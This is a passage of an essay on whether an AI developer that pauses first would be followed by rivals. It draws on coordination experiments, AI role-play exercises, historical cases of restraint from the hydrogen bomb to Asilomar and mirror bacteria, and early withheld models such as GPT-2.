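In Milinski's game, five players can make up for a sixth who pays nothing, so the game doesn't capture the risk from a single AI team that builds something lethal, which five other teams can't offset by being careful.

The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied a game closer to this in 1990. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

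0.60 + 0.20 × lowest number in the group − 0.10 × own number

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. This is a stag hunt with many players, because 7 is the best choice only if all the others choose it too.

In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number soon fell to 1 and stayed there. But almost all the pairs who played together repeatedly settled on 7. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them will choose 7. A single partner therefore has to be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 14 others deciding independently has to be about 95% likely to do so. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) also found, in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, that groups without a leader converged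 on the worst equilibrium in a game of this type.

The effect of group size probably carries over to AI, which is a reason to stop while only two or three teams need convincing. The pairs' success is less reassuring, because a player could choose 7 for a few rounds, lose a little money and wait for the partner to catch up. A team that lets its rival build superintelligence first may not get a second chance.

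### One player goes first

Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003), in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, asked whether countries that cut pollution on their own inspire others to do the same. In their game, groups of five play repeatedly, and each player has 20 tokens per round to divide between two projects. A token in the harmful project pays its owner 0.7 but costs every member of the group 0.1, including the owner. A token in the harmless project pays 0.4. van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000), in *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, used the same rules and simplified a player's earnings to

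8 + 0.2 × own harmful tokens − 0.1 × the others' harmful tokens

Each harmful token therefore earns its owner 0.2 and reduces the other four players' combined earnings by 0.4. Each player earns 4 per round if everyone is completely selfish and 8 if nobody uses the harmful project. But a selfish player does best to put all 20 tokens into the harmful project whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

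In the version with a leader, one player chose first and the other four saw that choice before making their own. In the 2003 experiment, the leaders secretly worked with the researchers, who had told them to put in no more than 6 harmful tokens. Twelve groups each played ten rounds with a leader and ten without.

Without a leader, players put an average of 17.4 tokens into the harmful project. With one, the followers put in 13% less, or about 15 tokens. (The abstract of an earlier version, *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (2000), gives 15%.) The leaders themselves put in about 3. These averages imply the following earnings per round:

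| | Without a leader | With a leader |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Each follower | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| The whole group | 22.6 | 27.3 |

The group earned about a fifth more, but the leader's earnings fell by over 40%. Holding back reduced the leader's earnings by 2.9 per round, and the followers' cuts made up for only 0.9 of that.

A leader breaks even only if each follower cuts back at least half as much as the leader does. Giving up one harmful token lowers the leader's payoff by 0.2. If each of the four followers then gives up a fraction *a* of a token, the leader gets back 0.4*a*, so *a* has to be at least 0.5. The followers in this experiment cut back far less than that, giving up a little over 2 tokens each after the leader had given up about 14.

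Most experiments on first movers find that having one increases cooperation, but some don't. *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2011) contrasts a 2007 study by Güth and colleagues, which found a significant effect, with a 2003 study by Gächter and Renner, which didn't.

### Does it matter what the leader gives up?

The 2011 paper also tests whether followers care how much the example costs the leader. This time the researchers picked students at random to lead and let them decide for themselves. In one version, the leaders had the same payoffs as everyone else. In the other, they earned just as much from the harmless project as from the harmful one, so setting a good example cost them nothing. All 19 groups played both versions for ten rounds each, with about half starting with each version.

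The table compares the average number of harmful tokens in these groups with the figures from the 2003 experiment.

| Type of leader | Leader | Each follower |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | – | 17.4 |
| Instructed to set a very good example | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Chosen at random, normal costs, rounds 1–10 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Chosen at random, no costs, rounds 1–10 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| Chosen at random, normal costs, rounds 11–20 | 15.9 | 17.8 |
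| Chosen at random, no costs, rounds 11–20 | 12.0 | 17.1 |

Leaders cut back more when it cost them nothing, but followers behaved about the same either way. For each token the leader cut back, followers cut back 0.20 tokens when leading was costly and 0.08 when it was free, both well below the 0.5 needed to break even. Of 76 followers, 53 exactly matched the leader's choice more often when leading was costly, and 15 did so more often when it was free.

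van der Heijden and Moxnes explain this as a dislike of inequality. Suppose that leading is costly and everyone has matched the leader. A follower who puts in one more harmful token gains 0.2 but ends up 0.3 ahead of each of the others, who lose 0.1. The follower will resist this temptation only if being 0.3 ahead feels at least as bad as losing 0.2. If the leader isn't giving anything up, the followers have less reason to feel that they owe a sacrifice in return.

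If rival developers react in a similar way, they'll look at how much progress the first team gives up by pausing. A company that only withholds a model from customers gives up very little, so its example may not persuade them.

A larger sacrifice isn't necessarily much more persuasive, though. Followers behaved about the same whether the leader put in 3 tokens or 15. Using a model fitted to their 2000 data, van der Heijden and Moxnes estimate that a leader who cut back from 17.4 tokens to 10.4 would lose 11.5% of its earnings and get followers to cut back by 11.4%. The instructed leaders took a loss over three times as large, and their followers cut back only slightly more. The 2011 paper concludes that it is probably better for two countries to each make half the possible cut than for one to make all of it.

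That advice makes sense for pollution, where every ton avoided helps. For superintelligence, it depends on what "halfway" means. Two teams may achieve a lot if both stay just below a dangerous level of capability, but approaching that level at half speed only postpones the problem.

*Leading by Example* (2003) reports that followers of randomly chosen leaders put significantly fewer tokens into the harmful project than members of groups with no leader, even though the followers reacted little to how good the example was. Perhaps having someone go first matters in itself. But an AI team can't rely on this, since its rivals may not regard it as their leader.

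### How long the effect lasted

The effect of the leader's example faded within each set of ten rounds. In the 2000 study, followers used about 0.4 more harmful tokens each round, and the rate was similar in the experiment with instructed leaders. At that rate, they use almost 4 more tokens in the tenth round than in the first, which is more than the average reduction from the leader's example. Players become more selfish over time in almost all games of this kind, with or without a leader.

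When leading was free, 11 of the 19 randomly chosen leaders put in no harmful tokens in the first round, compared with 4 when it was costly. Most of these leaders also then moved towards what their followers were doing, even when restraint cost them nothing. They may have wanted to punish the followers, or just disliked earning less than them. A team that stops in the hope that others will follow may therefore start again if nobody does.

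By the second set of ten rounds, the followers were putting in 17 to 18 tokens, about as many as players without a leader in the 2003 experiment. The groups with instructed leaders showed no such decline between sets, possibly because those leaders never gave up. But those groups also had a leader for only one of the two sets, so their followers had less time to tire of the example.

Gächter and Renner (2014) found in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* that followers predict what others will do more from how the other followers behaved in the past than from what the leader is doing now. A leader therefore has trouble restoring cooperation once it has broken down. Similarly, the second AI team may pay less attention to the first team's pause than to whether the third and fourth teams are still racing. If so, the first team should try to get a public commitment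 from at least one other team before it stops.

### What a race would change

These experiments leave out the main temptation in a race. A harmful token earns its owner 0.2 no matter how few the leader puts in, so the leader's restraint doesn't make selfishness more profitable. But if the first AI team stops, its rival may find going ahead much more attractive because it can now win. The leader in the experiments also gets 20 new tokens in the next round, whereas an AI company that stops could lose its investors and staff.

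In another way, the game may be harsher than the real situation, because no follower in it has a selfish reason to hold back. Developers who believe their own system could kill them have a very strong selfish reason, and might follow the first team's restraint even if they cared nothing for fairness.

A response this small would also help less with superintelligence than with pollution. Pollution adds up, so a 13% cut by everyone else helps. But if the second team is six months from building superintelligence and becomes 13% slower after the first team stops, it still finishes in just under seven months, and the first team has given up its lead for a delay of less than a month.

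The participants were students in Bergen who could earn roughly $12 to $22 for an hour's play. They sat behind curtains, couldn't talk and didn't know who was in their group. The heads of AI companies know each other and can talk whenever they like, which usually helps people cooperate. But the students saw every choice immediately and accurately, whereas AI companies can hide what their best systems can do.

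The games make it plausible that some people will follow an example at their own expense, but also suggest that most won't follow it very far. I trust the direction of the effect more than the 13% figure.

### Role-playing an AI race

Players in role-play exercises can be tempted to win, and they may know far more about AI than students do. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about an AI race, participants play the United States, China and AI developers. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

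Facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years repeatedly saw players negotiate international agreements, and saw many challenges to those agreements. This suggests that informed people look for a way out of the race once they are in it, and that agreements are easier to reach than to keep. But facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns aren't a reliable basis for estimating how often a leading developer would pause or how often its rivals would follow.

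Even a precise count would partly reflect the design of the game. In Paris, the moderator decided how the chip ban affected the risk of war. Whether a reckless team wins or destroys the world may likewise depend on how hard the moderator thinks alignment is, and if the team destroys the world, the next group of players may hear about it and be more careful. People who accept an invitation to spend a day on AI risk are also probably more worried about it than the average executive or minister, and all they can lose by pausing is the game.

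RAND, a US research organisation, has been running exercises on how the US government should respond to advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a sequence built around a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Each exercise in the series combines an acute national crisis with a sign that far more powerful AI is coming. RAND explains in another report, on four runs of a different scenario, that participants play the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. They discuss options their staff have prepared and recommend one.

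The players in these exercises decide what a government should do, and none of them has to choose between pausing their own company's system and losing to a competitor. The exercises are therefore more relevant to whether a state would force its developers to stop than to whether a developer would stop voluntarily. Nobody plays the foreign rival whose reaction matters most to the first team, either.

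The organisers of an exercise could test the question directly by running the same scenario many times, telling the leading team to pause in half of the games and race in the other half, and recording what the second team does next. They would need many games. If the second team followed in three pauses out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 65%. That range includes both the 24% that made stopping first worthwhile in one earlier example and the 57% needed in another.

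## States and scientists who held back first

Governments and scientists have occasionally faced this choice with more at stake than the players in those exercises had. They could build or do something dangerous, others would probably be able to do it soon, and someone suggested that they hold back first. The hydrogen bomb is the closest parallel to the first team's position, although the United States rejected the suggestion.

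### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to fuse light atoms, and its makers can increase its power almost without limit by adding cheap fuel. In 1949 nobody knew how to make one work. The United States had more than a hundred fission bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first in August of that year, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. The historian David Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet Union didn't have enough plutonium for a third bomb until 28 December.

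Some American physicists and politicians wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons programme, consulted its scientific advisers. Eight of the nine members of this General Advisory Committee (1949), including its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, met in October. They estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but all eight advised against making it.

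The committee's members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They hoped this would set an example, but they thought the United States would be safe even if nobody followed it, because if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, the Americans could retaliate about as effectively with their large stock of fission bombs. The committee also wanted the United States to stay ahead in fission weapons by studying ways to produce more material for them and developing versions for use on the battlefield.

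The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say publicly that starting to develop it would be wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because instruments abroad would very probably detect a test.

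### Truman's question

The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb, so President Harry Truman asked for advice from a committee made up of the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described what followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, asked Oppenheimer and a colleague why American restraint would make the Soviet Union hold back too. Acheson found their answers unconvincing, and Bundy says neither man ever gave a solid reason. The military chiefs argued that stopping alone wouldn't prevent anyone else from building the bomb, and that the United States couldn't tolerate being without it if the Soviet Union had it.

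The committee met with Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to an aide who probably heard the story from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When everyone nodded, he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead."

In the earlier calculation, the first team's decision depended on *q*, the chance that the others would hold back if it did. Truman asked whether his rival *could* build the bomb and, because it could, effectively set *q* at zero. Every later team is by definition able to build superintelligence, so a first team that used his test would never wait.

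### Whether the United States could have waited

The two countries then held the following tests. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is a thousandth of that. The Nagasaki bomb released about 20 kilotons.)

| Date | Country | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design, 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large fission bomb, 500 kilotons |
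| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer Cake", partly powered by fusion, about 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb that could easily be adapted for aircraft, 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true hydrogen bomb, a few megatons |

Supporters of Truman's decision often counted the Layer Cake as the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which puts the Soviet Union only about nine months behind. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had wanted the bomb, thought the decision had come just in time. But the Layer Cake's design couldn't produce explosions of unlimited size. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) compares tests of corresponding designs and finds a gap of three years. (The Layer Cake was still a formidable weapon. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, point out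 that aircraft could carry it.)

Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, used these dates in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway. The United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, so it would already have had King, or something like it, when the Layer Cake went off. The Americans would have detected that explosion immediately, recognised that it was partly thermonuclear and begun a crash programme of their own.

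The Americans actually took 33 months from Truman's announcement to the Mike test. York thought they would have needed no longer if they had started in August 1953, because they would have had better computers and more experience with small fusion reactions. They would have tested a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In what he called the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States would have been between two months ahead and five months behind. York thought a gap of that size would not have mattered, since it takes years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons.

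He considered another outcome more likely. Without the Mike test, Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design existed and could not have studied the test's fallout for clues. He guessed that they would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to develop it, in which case the United States would have kept a substantial lead despite waiting over three years.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption about when an invention would have been made. The design behind Mike depended on an idea that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had in 1951, while preparing a test the Americans had planned in response to the first Soviet bomb. Nobody can be sure that someone in a later programme would have had the same idea on schedule. But York also argued that the existing American fission bombs would have deterred an attack even if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first.

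The first team able to build superintelligence can't assume it is in a similar position. York's argument works because coming second would have done the United States very little harm, but a team that expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage believes coming second would do it great harm. The Americans could also tell from a distance when to start again. A team that plans to wait until its rival does something alarming must be able to detect it early enough to respond.

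Bundy accepted York's technical case but didn't think it could have helped Truman. A president who had decided alone not to build the hydrogen bomb, and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough, would have suffered enormous political damage even if the country was safe. The heads of AI companies might face a similar reaction from their investors.

### What the Soviet Union would have done

Records that became available after the Cold War suggest some Soviet hesitation over the hydrogen bomb, although Bundy wrote that there was no evidence of any. German Goncharov, a physicist who helped design the 1955 Soviet bomb, writes in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that Soviet scientists had drawn up their first recommendations for organising superbomb research by mid-1949. Senior officials then put off any new decision until the day of Truman's announcement. The committee that oversaw the Soviet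 bomb project discussed the matter within four days, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered its scientists to build a thermonuclear bomb.

Truman's decision apparently triggered the Soviet one, but the opposite decision might not have prevented it. Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1946, and a second group, including Andrei Sakharov, had joined them in 1948. A government waiting to see what its rival does may go ahead a year later even if the rival does nothing.

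Sakharov, who designed the Layer Cake and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do, and that they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and hurried on either way. According to a review in Amok Dispatch, Holloway, whose history of the Soviet bomb draws on interviews with many of the scientists, has similar doubts because of Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

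Sakharov knew the Soviet system far better than any American, but he was a junior physicist in 1949 and didn't see how Stalin made such decisions. His view of Stalin's character is therefore an informed guess. Goncharov's dates are firmer evidence, but they help answer a narrower question. Together, the two sources suggest that the United States could have delayed the Soviet bomb but probably couldn't have prevented it.

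A delay might still have been useful. Stalin died in March 1953, and York thought it at least possible that Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms control more seriously than Truman and Stalin had, could have agreed to do without the hydrogen bomb if nobody had built it yet. He put the chance at much less than even, but thought such an agreement was worth a small risk. A first team could similarly argue for waiting because its rivals might have more cooperative leaders in a few years, although the new leaders might also be worse.

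Later events support York's claim that the American tests helped Soviet scientists. A month after Mike, Beria ordered them to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. After Bravo, Goncharov writes, they finally realized that an efficient method existed and that the Americans had found it. They had already ruled out the alternatives, so it had to be a two-stage bomb, and by the end of April 1954 they had worked out how to build one. But they had begun looking for a two-stage design before Mike, so they might have found it anyway.

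A first team has a reason not to demonstrate its system, because a rival that knows something is possible will search harder. But announcing that it is holding back could have the same effect. The advisory committee wanted the government to renounce the hydrogen bomb while describing its enormous power. When a British newspaper reported in October 1945 that scientists could now make bombs a hundred times more powerful than those used on Japan, the leaders of the Soviet project took up the subject within a week, according to Physics Today (1996).

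### The test ban that nobody proposed

Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he saw, stopping alone or building the hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. But Fermi and Rabi had come close to a third, which Bundy reconstructed as a ban on thermonuclear tests. Each country could have continued theoretical work, but neither could have been sure that its bomb worked without testing it, and the other side would have detected the test with the same methods that had revealed the first Soviet explosion. The agreement wouldn't have needed foreign inspectors, whom the Soviet Union always rejected at that time.

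Fermi and Rabi's pledge would also have addressed Truman's question better than Oppenheimer's unconditional promise did. If the Soviet Union had refused the pledge or broken it, the United States could have gone ahead, probably without having lost much time.

Nobody asked the two physicists to elaborate, and Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied their proposal. The debate was secret, so outsiders couldn't take up the proposal. Even George Kennan, Acheson's senior adviser on the subject, didn't know how many bombs the country had. The bomb's supporters and opponents had also quarreled so bitterly that neither side was looking for a compromise. Bundy complained that nobody tried to get a ban, though he didn't claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

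A ban would have prevented hydrogen bombs only if it began before the first test. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born", according to the transcript in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, privately tried to persuade Acheson that the last chance for a ban was disappearing, but by then preparations for the test had too much momentum to stop.

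Unfortunately, the tests were also what frightened the people in charge, as Holloway describes. Eisenhower said that science seemed ready to give people the power to erase human life from the planet. Churchill wrote to him that four or five of the new bombs could wipe out several million people in London. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation. By the mid-1950s the leaders of all the nuclear powers understood that a nuclear war would be unacceptable, and knew that the others understood it too. This shared fear probably helped to prevent a war, but it came too late to stop the bomb from being built. With superintelligence, leaders might not see a convincing demonstration of the danger until even later, when the disaster is already happening.

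### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons regardless of what other countries did. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

Nixon's advisers didn't think he was giving up much by renouncing biological weapons. Diseases act slowly and can spread back to the attacker, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, so poorer countries might have learned from American research how to threaten the United States. By that reasoning, stopping would have made sense even if no other country stopped.

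At first, other countries seemed to follow the example. The Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in sponsoring the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Countries began signing it in 1972, and more than 180 have now joined. But the convention provides for no routine inspections, and soon after signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

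Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He stopped believing this in December 1991, when he visited the former American sites with a Soviet delegation and found that they had shut down. This fits Sakharov's prediction about the hydrogen bomb, since the United States had stopped and said so publicly, but the people it most wanted to influence thought it was lying.

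Alibek's account shows that sincerely giving up biological weapons wasn't enough to convince Soviet officials that the United States had done so. A first team that pauses its work inside a closed building should expect the same disbelief. The account doesn't prove that an earlier visit would have changed Soviet policy, since officials who wanted the weapons had a motive to believe that the other side had them.

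Nixon was wrong about the Soviet Union, but this deception did the United States very little harm because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. If a second team secretly built superintelligence while the first one waited, the first might have no such protection.

### Two offers between nuclear rivals

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union began testing again in February 1987.

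Doubts about cheating only partly explain the American refusal to stop testing. In 1986 Gorbachev allowed American scientists to set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site. President Reagan's government still refused to stop, saying it needed tests to keep its existing weapons reliable and to develop new ones. It also pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, so a pause was convenient for Moscow.

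Six years later, a different offer succeeded. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons from other countries and destroy them, and would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced very similar measures on 5 October, and the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without negotiating a treaty.

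These promises were almost impossible to check because neither government let the other count its short-range warheads, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises. The offer worked anyway, because both sides had come to see the weapons as a liability. The Soviet army was leaving eastern Europe, so there was no longer a front line to use them on. A failed coup in Moscow that August had also made both governments worry about who might get hold of Soviet warheads if the country fell apart. Each side still had thousands of long-range weapons in case the other cheated.

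Gorbachev's earlier example had some effect. His 1991 reply included another halt to testing, and in 1992 the US Congress halted American tests, seven years after he had first asked for this. By then the Cold War was over, so his example may have contributed very little. In any case, a first team with a six-month lead can't wait seven years for others to reciprocate.

### Keeping fission secret

Scientists have also tried to hold back without government orders. Early in 1939, a few weeks after German chemists discovered fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that each split uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others. If so, a chain reaction could power a bomb, and Nazi Germany might build it. In February he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group, suggesting that they keep any evidence of such neutrons out of the journals.

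Szilard and Fermi, both working in New York, soon found the neutrons and agreed to delay their papers, though Fermi was reluctant. Joliot's group found them too and published in March. When Szilard's friends sent another appeal, Joliot refused. He thought it came too late because some of the news was already out, and he had no assurance that every other laboratory would comply. In April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Within days, German physicists had alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb or a new source of power. The New York group gave up and published as well.

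Only a handful of laboratories could have done this work, and they only had to give up the credit for getting there first, but that was enough to defeat the plan. Joliot wasn't indifferent to Hitler, but scientists built their careers by publishing quickly, and once one group published, the others' silence was pointless.

The same idea worked a year later, in 1940, when American scientists set up a committee on publication. Authors and journal editors could send it papers on fission before publishing them, and it advised them what to hold back. The journals recorded when they received each paper, so authors could publish after the war and still get credit. This removed the original obstacle, which was the fear of losing that credit. By then much of Europe was at war, so the danger was easier to believe in, and Joliot's group had stopped publishing. British scientists also kept their results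 to themselves.

One result that Fermi and Szilard held back concerned graphite, which can slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mistake slowed them, but a paper by Fermi would probably have corrected it.

In 1942, however, a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed from this that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. Spies had already told the Soviet government much more. According to a review of Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books, Soviet intelligence had obtained a secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible.

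This restraint was also limited. Szilard wanted to keep the knowledge from Germany but did not object to an American bomb at the time, and the secrecy he and his colleagues agreed on helped the American side win the race.

### Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

The best-known case of scientists holding back for everyone's safety began in July 1974. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other, genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. Nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria would be dangerous.

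Scientists everywhere appear to have complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with rules requiring stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into formal guidelines in 1976. As evidence accumulated that most of the work was harmless, the authorities relaxed the rules.

Berg's group could ask for a moratorium because its members were giving up their own experiments. The moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered a small part of the field, so the sacrifice was small. Anyone who broke it would have found it hard to publish the results or get another grant. An accident would have infected the researchers first, so they were cautious partly out of self-interest.

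The rules came under more strain once scientists were competing for a valuable result. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco were racing a group at Harvard to clone the gene for insulin, and they used a piece of DNA before the authorities had certified it. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The breach was minor and harmed nobody, but it happened only two years after Asilomar, in a field that had become famous for its restraint.

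Biologists are now trying to show similar restraint with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. All natural proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape. Immune systems could fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale.

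They recommended that nobody try to create a mirror cell unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Scientists and funders held further meetings in Europe and Asia in 2025. Few people now defend building a complete mirror cell, but people still disagree about how far to restrict the steps towards one, because individual mirror molecules could make useful, long-lasting drugs. A mirror version of the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins, would be valuable to drug makers but would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell.

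Mirror bacteria are in one respect the closest match to the dilemma over superintelligence, because a single escape could be irreversible and would threaten whoever caused it. But the 38 scientists estimated in 2024 that the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody in 2026 is in the first team's position. Researchers are giving up a distant possibility, with no investors waiting and no rival about to overtake them. If the estimate is right, their restraint won't be fully tested until the mid-2030s. Berg's moratorium was more demanding, because researchers could have done those experiments immediately.

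This suggests that scientists should agree on limits early, while nobody has much to lose. The first team able to build superintelligence has already missed that opportunity.

### When others followed

The cases in which somebody actually held back first look like this:

| Case | What the first mover gave up | Whether others followed | Whether they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Credit for a discovery | No | Yes, by reading journals |
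| Fission papers, 1940 | Very little, since journals protected the credit | Yes, among allies | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons of doubtful military value | Many did, but the Soviet Union cheated | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few months of some experiments | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Tests for 18 months | Not until 1992 | Largely |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Weapons that had become a liability | Yes, within eight days | Hardly at all |

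Surprisingly, whether the others could check that the first side had stopped (the last column) doesn't explain whether they followed (the column before it). Joliot and Reagan carried on even though they could have checked, while Gorbachev followed in 1991 without being able to count American warheads. Whether the others already had their own reasons to stop mattered more. Checking would have been most useful with biological weapons, where each side might have been willing to stop if it had believed the other.

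In the cases where restraint worked, cheating also couldn't have gained anyone much. A laboratory that ignored Berg's letter might have published first, and a country that hid some short-range warheads would still have faced thousands of long-range ones. Neither could have used its advantage to shut everyone else out permanently.

Superintelligence is worse in this respect but may be better in another, because it could harm its own makers, as a dangerous microbe would and a stored hydrogen bomb wouldn't. Within months of the warning, biologists agreed to stop, although they disagreed about how great the danger was. Later teams have a selfish reason to follow the first team if they see superintelligence as something like a mirror bacterium, but if they see it as a hydrogen bomb, they will probably ask, as Truman did, whether their rivals can build it.

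### How representative the cases are

These cases are famous partly because of how they ended. People can cite Asilomar to show that restraint works or Biopreparat to show that it doesn't. The Soviet Union could even count as evidence for either side, because it followed the American example in signing the Biological Weapons Convention but built the weapons anyway.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, looks at a wider range of technologies and disputes the common belief that people never turn down a useful one. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food, geoengineering and vaccines against a common kind of streptococcus, whose development American regulators obstructed for decades. In each case people had a strong incentive to go ahead, but many of them went slowly or not at all. She concludes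 that people commonly slow technologies down out of caution, even excessive caution.

This is good evidence that restraint is possible, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because she was looking for technologies that people had resisted. To estimate that rate, someone would have to list dangerous and tempting technologies before finding out whether people resisted each one.

Most of her examples also involve regulators, public opposition or shared taboos. Few involve a leader that stopped in the hope that its rivals would too. Slowing a technology in most places often suffices. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became twin girls, breaking a restraint that almost everyone else in his field had kept. A court sent him to prison, and other scientists didn't rush to copy him. The restraint held because his defection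 affected only a few people.

No historical sample can include a technology that killed everyone when one party failed to hold back, because nobody would have survived to record it. The historical record is therefore better evidence of how often people hold back than of what happens if one of them doesn't.

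## AI models withheld from release

AI developers already face smaller versions of this choice. Several times since 2019, a company has withheld a finished model from the public because it thought the model was dangerous. None of these models came close to superintelligence, but these companies are the most likely to become the first team able to build it, and their rivals were often only weeks or months behind.

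### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several convincing paragraphs. The company at first published only a small version, with about a twelfth as many weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

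OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish his copy, but he changed his mind after people at OpenAI and elsewhere talked to him. He didn't think GPT-2 itself was very dangerous, but he worried that if somebody always published a copy of a withheld model, laboratories would stop being careful and one of them would eventually build something more dangerous. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original, so he gave up less by withholding it than he had expected.

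On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, released a full-size copy that had taken about $50,000 of computing to train. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such a model to learn how to detect machine-written text.

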